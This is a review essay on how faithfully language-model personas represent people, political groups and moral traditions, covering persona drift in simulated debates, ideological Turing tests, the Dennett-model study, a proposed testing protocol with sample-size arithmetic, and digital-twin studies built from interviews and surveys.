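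| Model | Playing respondents: base | Playing respondents: post-trained | Predicting answers: base | Predicting answers: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at playing respondents, but made two of them better at predicting what respondents say. This fits Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that models often contain more information about a population than their personas show. The base models were still not very accurate, doing about as well as a guess that splits responses equally among the answers.

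The comparison between groups is harder to reconcile with a slide towards one view. Differences between the base models' personas were about 70% as large as the real differences between groups, but those between the post-trained models' personas were about twice as large as the real ones. If post-training had pulled every persona towards the same opinions, the differences should have shrunk. A Republican persona may therefore begin as a caricature and move towards the model's usual view only once a conversation is under way.

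Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model asked to play a Republican gives the Assistant's imitation of one, so the same character shapes every persona. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that post-training just makes a model's output less random. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two. Because it measured accuracy, it also doesn't show whether post-training made the answers more cheerful or more left-wing.

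Other comparisons also suggest that post-training reduces variety. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models wrote more varied replies to Reddit conversations than their post-trained versions in every pair tested. *SimBench* found that post-training made models better at simulating people's answers to questions where most people agree, but worse where people are divided, as they are on most moral controversies.

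### How far a prompt moves a model's politics

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and compared their answers under left-wing and right-wing prompts. Telling models to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most of them, even when the instructions spelled out positions on nine issues. Prompts that included a few answered political questions shifted the models' answers more, mainly on economic questions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted readily with every method, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted in English, even with nine answered questions.

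Some of the shifts may reflect more frequent "yes" answers rather than a change in political views. When the researchers reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved in the wrong direction. A model that answered "yes" more often after left-wing examples, whatever the question, would look more left-wing on the original questions and more right-wing on the reversed ones.

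A model's own leanings can also affect its personas' moral judgments. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality. The personas judged 131 personal disputes on a scale from 1 (blame the person describing the dispute) to 5 (blame the others). The researchers had chosen disputes on which human judges averaged exactly 3. In three of the four models, every group of personas averaged below 3, and GPT-4o with no persona averaged 2.86. Authoritarian personas blamed the person describing the dispute more than libertarian ones did, but both groups leaned the same way as the model.

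### When others argue back

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that personas drift during conversation. The researchers had a model write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas, which then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third speaker, told only "You are an American", represented the model's default views. Between rounds, each speaker rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, without seeing earlier ratings.

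The default speaker's ratings stayed steady while the partisans' ratings moved towards them. The partisans still shifted in that direction when the researchers removed the default speaker. Republicans talking only to other Republicans also became more moderate.

To test whether the model's own views caused this, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers from a partisan persona and repeated the debates. After training on Republican answers, all the speakers, including the Democrats, rated climate change as less serious. The models are now old, but this is still good causal evidence, because changing the model's views changed the personas' views while their descriptions stayed the same.

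*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with six models, including the much newer GPT-6-sol. Six Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question, talked for three rounds and reported their positions privately. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides. On most questions, groups reached roughly the same position whether they had started divided or unanimous, and that position was on the side most personas had favoured in an earlier survey.

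The researchers then reran the discussions, showing each persona only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same split as when the personas could hear one another. Asking GPT-6-sol's personas the question again, with no speeches in between, changed only 16% of answers. Much of the movement therefore seems to come from a persona's own talking. A one-line reminder of each persona's starting position greatly reduced the movement.

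In a further test, personas read an argument against their position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as coming from their own previous turn. Fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. Politeness towards the other speakers therefore doesn't seem to explain the switching. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model can change its answer without being persuaded. On factual questions where copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, 37% of answers changed even when the model received no information from the other copies.

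Models sometimes give way to other models, but how often depends on the model and the debate format. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models without personas debate 1,000 dilemmas from an online forum. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed at first on 464 of them. Gemini later changed its verdict on 412 and GPT-4.1 on six. When the models spoke in turn instead of at the same time, GPT-4.1 followed the others much more. A persona may therefore hold firm because of the model or the speaking order, so researchers need to compare it with the same model without a persona.

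A persona's description still has some influence. In the debates that Liu and colleagues ran, libertarian personas and those high in openness reached agreement more often, while authoritarian ones held out longer.

### What drift does to a moral discussion

In a hypothetical panel on assisted dying, one model plays a stern Kantian, a strict Catholic and a utilitarian. The Catholic first says that assisted dying is always wrong, but by the third round he is talking about individual circumstances. Models giving religious advice similarly abandoned Catholic teaching under pressure. The Kantian now says that principles need flexibility, and all three support a law with careful safeguards.

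If each persona would have reached this same position by talking to itself, the panel has only stated the model's usual view three times, though a reader might take the result for a compromise between three traditions. The reader also misses the two positions that were most important to include.

Grading the quality of the conversation won't reveal the problem. Jang and colleagues had two language models grade the discussions for justification, respect, concern for the common good and how well the speakers responded to one another. Personas that couldn't see each other's statements scored at least as well on the first three as those in real discussions.

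A persona can change its verdict and still represent its theory faithfully. A Kantian who thinks it wrong to lie to the murderer at the door could change his mind after hearing Korsgaard's argument, which relies on Kant's own principles. If he gives way because both sides have a point, he is no longer reasoning as a Kantian. So the test is whether the reason for the change counts as a reason under the theory.

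### People moderate too

Real people also change their minds in discussion, so a persona that never did would be unfaithful too. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that participants' opinions became less spread out in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public study an issue and discuss it. But Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an English study in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised, the opposite of what the Republican personas did.

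To find out how much movement is realistic, *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing 107 controversial topics. It then built a digital twin of each participant from their demographic details, initial opinion and reasons. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by an average of 0.10 among people and 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. The twins also moved towards their partners' views more strongly than people did.

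One participant distrusted the mainstream news, which he saw as biased and owned by billionaires. He still distrusted it in the last round, but his twin announced "a change of heart" and moved from one end of the scale to the other. After the model was trained on the human conversations, its twins converged by 0.06, slightly less than people did.

Jang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. During the final three-day session, support for finishing them among panel members who took a side went from 59.3% to 59.2%. Support among personas based on real survey respondents shifted by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction. Some panel members may have switched sides in opposite directions, leaving the total steady, but this can't be checked because the organisers didn't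 release individual answers from the later surveys.

Neither comparison involved people chosen for their commitment to a moral theory or a strict religious tradition, and such people may moderate their views less than the general public does. Researchers could test this by recruiting committed Kantians and strict traditionalists, then having some discuss a dilemma with people who disagree with them while others answer the same questions twice without the discussion. Personas matched to each person would do the same. If discussion moderated the personas' views more than the people's, after accounting for the change from answering twice, the extra moderation would be a loss of fidelity.

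## How can a persona be tested against real adherents?

Committed Kantians or traditionalist believers can also judge a persona directly, by trying to distinguish its answers from those of people who share their view. People have tested one another this way since 2011, and the results have often depended on who judged and how dull the questions were.

### Caplan's proposal

In the original Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The ideological Turing test replaces the machine with a person who pretends to hold an ideology they oppose. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) with a way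 to test the claim. He would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and libertarian judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters.

In this design the judges hold the view themselves and can ask follow-up questions, which most later versions left out. Caplan also wanted a fair comparison. An economist's failure to explain a philosopher's politics doesn't show much, because the subject is outside his field. For the same reason, comparing a Kantian persona with just anyone willing to pretend to be a Kantian would make the test too easy for the persona.

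The first attempts were informal. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, a libertarian, wrote as a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But they already knew he was a libertarian, as he pointed out in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011).

Leah Libresco, then an atheist, ran a blind test on her religion blog in which readers guessed which "Christian" answers came from real Christians. According to *Christian Round Winners*, 78% of respondents took Libresco for a Christian, compared with 76% for the real Christian who won the round. Two other atheists convinced only 23% and 27%. Outsiders differ widely in skill, so a researcher comparing a persona with them needs several.

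Libresco's judges didn't always rely on good evidence. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, she recalls a Catholic who did very well as a fake atheist because many atheist judges thought no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. The Christians also had an easier time than the atheists because she had given them boring questions with predictable answers. Caplan, who voted in her test, wrote in another post on Econlib (2011) that he suspected anyone who dwelt on the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering), because he thought it troubled Christians more than it troubled atheists. He may have been wrong about that, but at least he was judging the reasons people gave.

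### Two larger trials

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people for three reasons that someone on their own side of a debate might give and three that an opponent might give. The debates were about veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. The researchers removed insults and put every reason into the first person. For example, they changed "They might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles", because the original wording would have shown that an opponent wrote it. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them.

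An imitation passed if real members of the group agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Brand and colleagues take this as evidence of considerable mutual understanding.

On veganism, vegans and non-vegans each passed 71% of the time when imitating the other side, but the vegans had a lower threshold to meet. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average rating of only 4.49, which the researchers rounded to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation of a non-vegan therefore needed only a 4 to pass, while a non-vegan's imitation of a vegan needed a 6, or "agree". When the researchers required at least a 6 for both groups, the vegans' pass rate fell to 32%, but many of the non-vegans' own reasons would presumably have failed too.

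Non-vegans agreed slightly more with reasons for veganism (4.55) than with reasons against it (4.49), so a judge's agreement is poor evidence that a reason comes from the judge's own side. Judges of a persona should instead say whether someone who shares their view would give that reason.

In the other large trial, Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote short essays of at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half told the truth and half pretended, and anyone who convinced most readers earned a bonus. Another 746 partisans, paid for accuracy, couldn't tell real members of their own party from impostors, and were no better at judging their own party than the other one. They mostly erred by believing people too readily. A statistical classifier got about 70% right, so the real and fake essays differed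 in some way that readers missed.

A persona that passed this test would only have matched what an ordinary member of the opposite party can do in 100 words. Longer essays or live questioning might make the test harder, although real members might sound less convincing too. The topic also matters, since Experimental History mentions an earlier study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at imitating supporters and opponents of Obamacare.

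### Trials with language models

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the standard Turing test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. A persona can be substitutable and still unfaithful, because it is much easier to sound human than to sound like a member of a particular community, such as the Mennonites.

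In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish, expecting a model to do worse than in English. Each of 36 judges questioned a Finnish speaker and ChatGPT 5.2. In their final verdicts, 17 judges correctly identified the person, 16 mistook the model for the person and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did a little better when they relied on memories, emotions and tastes.

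The researchers counted this as a pass because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. But 36 verdicts are too few to establish much, and the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35% to about 68%. At the upper end, judges would spot the model about two times out of three, which wouldn't be a pass.

Sociologists have used the same format for two decades to test whether human outsiders can pass as members of a group. Segersven and Henttonen cite a study in which second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns, even though they had grown up in Finland. In another study they cite, a model took part in a test among rock climbers. Its answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear or the discipline of training, a weakness that questions about terminology would not have revealed.

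Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *Individual Turing Test*, that judges need to know the people being imitated. They built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the volunteer's real answers and the imitations' answers by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. The strangers had only a short profile of the volunteer.

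The friends ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers significantly preferred one system's answers to the volunteer's own, and that system was among those the friends ranked lowest. The study is tiny, but the problem probably applies to personas of groups as well, because judges who have never met a Mennonite can only say whether a persona fits their idea of one.

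### The Dennett study

The best-known test on a philosopher used Daniel Dennett, who wrote mainly about consciousness and free will. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained Davinci, a version of GPT-3, on Dennett's works, with his permission. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly.

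The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the model's 51% of the time, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs did so 48% of the time. People without this background picked correctly close to 20% of the time. On two questions, about robots and free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

The experts did worse than the researchers had predicted, as Strasser (2023) notes in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*. Still, 51% out of five is better than it may sound. If an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses at random, the share recognised, k, satisfies

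k + (1 − k) / 5 = 0.51

which gives k ≈ 0.39. With the same ability and only two answers to choose from, the experts would have been right about 69% of the time. Scores from tests with different numbers of options therefore aren't directly comparable.

The researchers kept the answers similar in length and format. They also used plagiarism software to check whether the model was just copying. Strasser reports that the software found 5% overlap with existing text, including Dennett's works, which is below the level that normally raises suspicion. It flagged no passage as copied from the training texts.

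The experts were choosing the answer that seemed most like Dennett, which doesn't show that the model's answers were right about his philosophy. The researchers warned that the answers did not reliably represent his views. An answer can have his vocabulary, jokes and way of setting up an argument but still get his position wrong. For example, Dennett thought that we have the kind of free will worth wanting even if the laws of nature determine everything we do. If a model wrote, in his style, that free will is a useful illusion, a reader who knew his style better than his arguments could easily choose that answer.

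The study also wasn't a full Turing test, because nobody could ask a follow-up question. Asking why the illusion is useful might have exposed the mistake. GPT-3 is very old, and a current model would probably be harder to tell from Dennett. It would then matter more whether the model represents his views correctly or only sounds like him.

### 535 physicists and philosophers

Researchers can also test personas without judges by giving people and personas the same questionnaire. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) gave personas a survey that 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had already answered. It covered scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. The main rival to realism is instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction. Respondents rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist",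 from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right").

GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered as each of the 535 people. For a physicist, the prompt gave the person's field, years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied. For a philosopher, it gave the person's position in the debate, so the prompt already contained a large part of the answer.

The personas' average answers were fairly close to the people's, differing across the 30 statements by 8.4 points on average for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The physicists and their personas differed by only 0.3 points on whether electrons exist, but by 24.6 on whether general relativity is just a tool for making predictions and building things like GPS. Two other models, GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano, did about equally well on the physicists, with average differences of 8.6 and 8.5 points.

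The personas matched the spread of people's ratings much less closely. People's ratings had a larger standard deviation than the personas' ratings, by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The personas' ratings also clustered around a middle value, while people's ratings either covered the whole scale or piled up near one end.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue that a judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart, because the error bars always overlap. But those bars show how much individuals vary, so overlap means that a judge couldn't tell much from one rating. Given a hundred ratings of the same statement, a judge could often recognise the personas by how tightly their ratings cluster.

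The personas were also more consistent than the people, who more often agreed with both realist and instrumentalist statements. The researchers provocatively suggest that this might make machines the better philosophers. But it also makes the personas inaccurate representations of physicists, just as personas of American voters are inaccurate when they link opinions on different issues too strongly.

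On a scale where 100 is complete realism, real physicists scored on average 4.3 points higher than real philosophers of science, but 7.7 points higher than the physicist personas. By that measure, a philosopher of science would have been a better stand-in for a physicist than the persona was. The physicist personas did score higher than the philosopher personas, matching the order of the real groups, but by only 2.3 points.

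### A protocol

These trials suggest a procedure for testing, say, a Kantian persona:

1. Define the target and list its schools. A test of present-day Kantians, for example, has to accept both Kant's and Korsgaard's answers to the murderer at the door.
2. Recruit two separate groups of adherents, one to answer and one to judge. Include dissenters and people from the smaller schools. A researcher who looks for Catholics only through parish offices will mostly find regular churchgoers.
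3. Write new cases and don't publish them. Ask the first group for a verdict on each case and for their reasons in their own words. Repeat a few cases some weeks later to see how often people change their own answers.
4. Have informed outsiders answer the same cases as if they were adherents, with a bonus for convincing the judges. Utilitarians who teach courses on Kant would be a good choice.
5. Have the persona answer each case as many times as there are adherents who answered it, with the same model and prompt that users will get.
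6. Hide the source of every answer from the judges. Show them pairs in which one answer comes from an adherent and the other from the persona or an outsider. Ask which one the adherent wrote and why, and let them put follow-up questions to both writers where possible.
7. Score verdicts, reasons and spread separately. Report each score beside the outsiders' score and beside how well adherents match one another.

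The outsiders in step 4 show how well an intelligent person can imitate adherents without sharing their view. Wang and colleagues used outsiders to test whether personas talk like a group's members or like other people's idea of those members. Here the outsiders also set a minimum standard for the persona. If the judges can spot the persona more easily than they can spot a utilitarian pretending to be a Kantian, the utilitarian would be a better choice than the persona for presenting the Kantian view in a classroom.

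The agreement among adherents in step 7 acts as a ceiling, because nobody can match a group more closely than its members match one another. But this needs some care. Suppose 80% of the Kantians say that a certain lie is permissible and 20% say it isn't. Two Kantians chosen at random give the same verdict 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The table compares them with outsiders and two invented personas:

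| Who answers | Say "permissible" | Match a random Kantian | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantians | 80% | 68% | – |
| Informed outsiders | 60% | 56% | 0.2 |
| Persona A | 80% | 68% | 0 |
| Persona B | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

Persona B scores above the ceiling because it always gives the majority's verdict. It would be the better choice for someone who only wants to predict what a Kantian will say. But it leaves one in five Kantians out of its picture of the group, and it is as far from the Kantians' spread of verdicts as the outsiders are. An agreement score above the ceiling is therefore a warning that a persona may be flattening differences within the group.

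The measure of spread needs its own ceiling, because two samples from the same group also differ by chance. In this example, if a researcher randomly splits 40 Kantians into two halves, the halves' answers will typically be about 0.1 apart. A persona within 0.1 of either half does about as well as a small sample of real Kantians would.

Scoring reasons takes more work. Two adherents who don't know who or what gave each reason can sort all the reasons into types, such as "the lie uses him merely as a means" or "he has no right to the truth". The researcher then compares how often each type appears among adherents, outsiders and personas, and should look more closely at any reason that only the persona gives. Expert rubrics like those in *MOREBENCH* can supplement this, but they don't measure how common a reason is among people who hold the theory.

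### How many judgments are enough?

Suppose 40 Kantian judges each see 20 pairs, with one answer from a Kantian and one from the persona. That makes 800 judgments. If they correctly pick the human 60% of the time, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 800) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. This assumes that every judgment is independent, which is unlikely because some judges are better than others. If the judgments that one person makes have a correlation of ρ, and each person makes m of them, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ρ = 0.05 and m = 20, the factor is about 1.4 and the margin becomes 4.7 points. The 800 judgments then carry about as much information as 410 independent ones.

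The judges' true accuracy probably lies between about 55% and 65%, so they can tell the persona from a Kantian somewhat better than chance. Adding judges would narrow this range more than giving each judge extra pairs. With the same total of 800 judgments, 80 judges seeing 10 pairs each would reduce the margin of error to 4.1 points, while 20 judges seeing 40 pairs each would raise it to 5.8.

If all 40 judges see the same 20 pairs, one clumsy answer from the persona affects 40 judgments. If judgments of the same pair also have a correlation of 0.05, the margin rises to about 6.7 points. Researchers can reduce the margin by using more cases and giving each judge a different selection. A persona test could also use a statistical model that allows for differences between raters, writers and individual arguments, as Brand and colleagues did.

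The test should set a limit beforehand, for example that the whole confidence interval for the judges' score must lie below 55%. If a persona could pass just because the score wasn't significantly different from 50%, the easiest way to pass would be to recruit very few judges. With 40 judges and 20 different pairs each, a persona could only just meet the 55% limit, because even a perfectly even split would give an interval from about 45% to 55%.

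Comparisons with outsiders need even more data. If judges pick the Kantian over the persona 60% of the time and over the outsider 56% of the time, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. If separate groups of judges saw the two kinds of pair, the 4-point difference has a margin of nearly 7, so the test wouldn't show whether the persona or the outsider was the better Kantian.

### When the result is misleading

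A persona can do well on such tests by giving bland answers. If it says that lying is a serious matter and that we must respect everyone involved, few Kantians will object, and some may prefer this to a real Kantian's awkward argument. Libresco's boring questions caused a similar problem, because anyone could guess what the other side would write. Pilot tests can identify cases on which adherents and outsiders give clearly different answers. Judges can also guess which of four theories an answer represents. If they assign real Kantians' answers to Kant 70% of the time but the persona's only 30%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, the persona's answers contain little that is distinctively Kantian.

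Adherents may also choose a flattering portrait over an accurate one. Catholic judges might favour a persona who never misses Mass and always forgives others. The Dennett researchers raised the related possibility that a model could produce a "supernormal" Dennett, whose answers seem more typical of him than his own. This could help explain why experts sometimes preferred the machine's answers. To reduce this risk, the instructions should ask judges what they would expect to hear from members of their community, including those they disagree with. The anonymous answers from step 3 can also be used to check the personas. If 15% of real Catholics admit to doubts about a teaching and no persona does, the portrait is too flattering, even if the judges like it.

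Style can distort the result in either direction. Judges may spot a persona with excellent Kantian reasons because it writes in neat paragraphs and never makes a typing error, or mistake a poor one for the real adherent because it writes casually, as ChatGPT did in Finnish. Matching the length of the answers helps, and Segersven and Henttonen did this by telling the model how many words the human had used. It is more thorough to have someone rewrite every answer in one plain style and show the new versions to different judges. If they pick the human 52% of the time instead of 60%, style probably accounted for most of the first judges' success above chance.

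Rewriting also removes details that may matter, such as how the members of a fishing cooperative talk. A persona of those members should get this right too, so researchers should report results for both the original and the rewritten versions.

Some cases test only the model's memory. Any large model's training data will include the murderer at the door, and probably Korsgaard's solution, so the model can repeat the discussion without being able to apply it to anything else. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera avoided part of this problem by using a model that predated the survey's publication. For current models, the safest approach is to write new cases and run them on a service that doesn't keep users' inputs for training. Including a few famous cases alongside altered versions also helps. In an altered version of the murderer case, a visitor might ask the receptionist at a women's refuge for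 a resident's room number. If the persona reasons well about the murderer and badly about the visitor, the model has probably memorised the first answer.

Using a model judge in place of the 40 Kantians would save money, but two older systems did poorly on similar tasks. When Experimental History gave GPT-4 the same task as its human readers, it classified even more of the fake statements as genuine than they did, including one that a writer had plainly meant as mockery. Strasser reports that an early version of GPTZero, a program for detecting machine-written text, classified all 40 of the Dennett model's answers as human. Newer judges are probably better, but researchers would have to check this against real adherents for each group.

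Software is more useful for finding differences that the judges missed. If a classifier can tell the persona's answers from adherents' answers when it hasn't seen either before, adherents can look at the words it relied on and decide whether those words reflect a different view or only a different way of writing.

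## What makes a persona more faithful?

When a persona fails such a test, the easiest change developers can try is a different prompt. They can also give the model more information about real people, train it on their answers, or replace a single persona with many.

### Rewording the prompt

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of creating the same persona, combining three prompt formats with three ways of signalling identity. The formats were a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and an interview that the model continues as the interviewee, who has already stated their race and gender. The identity signals were a plain label, a label with its category ("a person of race Hispanic"), and a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"). Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media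 bios for 15 combinations of race and gender, and answered 100 Pew questions for eight of those combinations.

In all five models, names and the interview format reduced the number of words that set a group's self-descriptions apart, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Groups also differed less in how many such words they had. For Llama 3.3 70B, the standard deviation between groups fell from an estimated 14 words to 8 with names and 9 with the interview format. OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when an English prompt told it directly to be Hispanic, but none when it received a name or an interview instead.

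The survey answers improved less. Lutz and colleagues measured them by Wasserstein distance, which is like total variation distance but also counts how far along the answer scale each answer would have to move. Random answers would score 0.25. With identity labels, the interview format reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 for the best model. With names, it stayed at 0.14 in every format.

So names made the personas sound less stereotyped without making their opinions more accurate, possibly because the model partly ignored the surname. Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions for comparison and assumed that race and gender shouldn't show in them, so a model that treated "Ms. Hernandez" as a generic person would score very well on their measure. Models also misread some names. Jeanbaptiste is a common surname among Black Americans, but a model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a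 history enthusiast from Paris. The interview format is the safer choice because it improved both speech and opinions and takes almost no extra effort.

### Two hours of interview

Even a better prompt contains only a few facts about the person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on policing. They put each full transcript into a prompt and told GPT-4o to imitate that person. The participants and their personas then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

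On average, the personas matched 68.9% of participants' original answers, and the participants repeated 81.3% of their own two weeks later. The often-quoted 85% accuracy is the first rate divided by the second. Personas given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology scored 71% on the same measure.

In a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and added more comparisons. The last column of this table divides each figure by people's own consistency:

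| Source of the answers | Answers matched (%) | Relative to people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to every question | 59.3 | 0.75 |
| Persona with demographic details | 60.4 | 0.76 |
| Persona with the interview | 69.4 | 0.87 |
| Persona with the interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.92 |
| Smaller model trained on interviews and survey answers | 75.2 | 0.95 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5 | 1 |

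Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75, so 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. Demographic details close about 5% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, but the interview closes half of it, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds.

The transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten questions, and evidence from which the model could infer the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

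The main cost is collecting the interviews. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A shorter interview might work nearly as well, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript. However, a random fifth of a two-hour conversation probably covers more subjects than a 24-minute conversation would.

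### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release from the journal's publisher, AAAS. The team built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and other matters. They then ran 19 pre-registered studies on new topics with the people and their twins, and compared them on 164 outcomes.

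They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also calculated how well the twins' answers correlated with people's, where 0 means no relationship:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
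| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic details made no significant difference to the twins' accuracy, but it did help them rank people. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Personas based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by 1 point on average, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

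The twins also estimated averages poorly. They missed the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error to expect from asking ten people. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- The twins differed too little from the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a persona with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.
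- They relied on stereotypes, since their answers were closer still to those of personas with only demographic details.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- They favoured certain views. For example, they trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms that help decide whom to hire.
- They were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they missed some well-known quirks in how people choose between products.

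The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks. Two personas running on the same model share all its tendencies, and people's answers contain some randomness that no twin could predict. Even a good twin's answers might therefore be closer to another persona's than to those of the person it imitates.

### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which twins built from the same data were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, slightly above Park and colleagues' 85%. Twins can therefore score high on this ratio and still show weak correlations on new topics.

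The two papers also calculate correlation differently. Suppose Ann rates three statements 7, 4 and 2, and Ben rates them 6, 5 and 1. A persona with no information about either of them answers 6, 4 and 2 for both. Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person, which gives the persona a score above 0.9 for both Ann and Ben, because it rates popular statements higher. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, which gives the persona a score of 0, because its answers are the same for Ann and Ben.

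A persona's faithfulness also depends on the type of question. An interview about someone's life reveals a lot about the attitudes that the General Social Survey covers, but probably less about whether that person would share a particular news article. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. Even with all the personal data, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. So the twins may have done poorly partly because the 500 answers reveal little about unfamiliar situations.

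The interview format is probably not what separates the studies. In the original version of their paper, Park and colleagues found that interviews worked better than survey answers, but with Claude Opus 5.5 the two were equally accurate. In that later version they also looked for the distortions that Peng and colleagues and others had reported:

| Measure | Demographic details | Interview and survey answers | People |
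|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of effects in five experiments, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Richer information removed about half of each distortion. It also made the personas more individual. They matched their own person's answers 73% of the time, up from 61% with demographic details alone, and matched the answers of a persona with no personal data 64% of the time, down from 75%.

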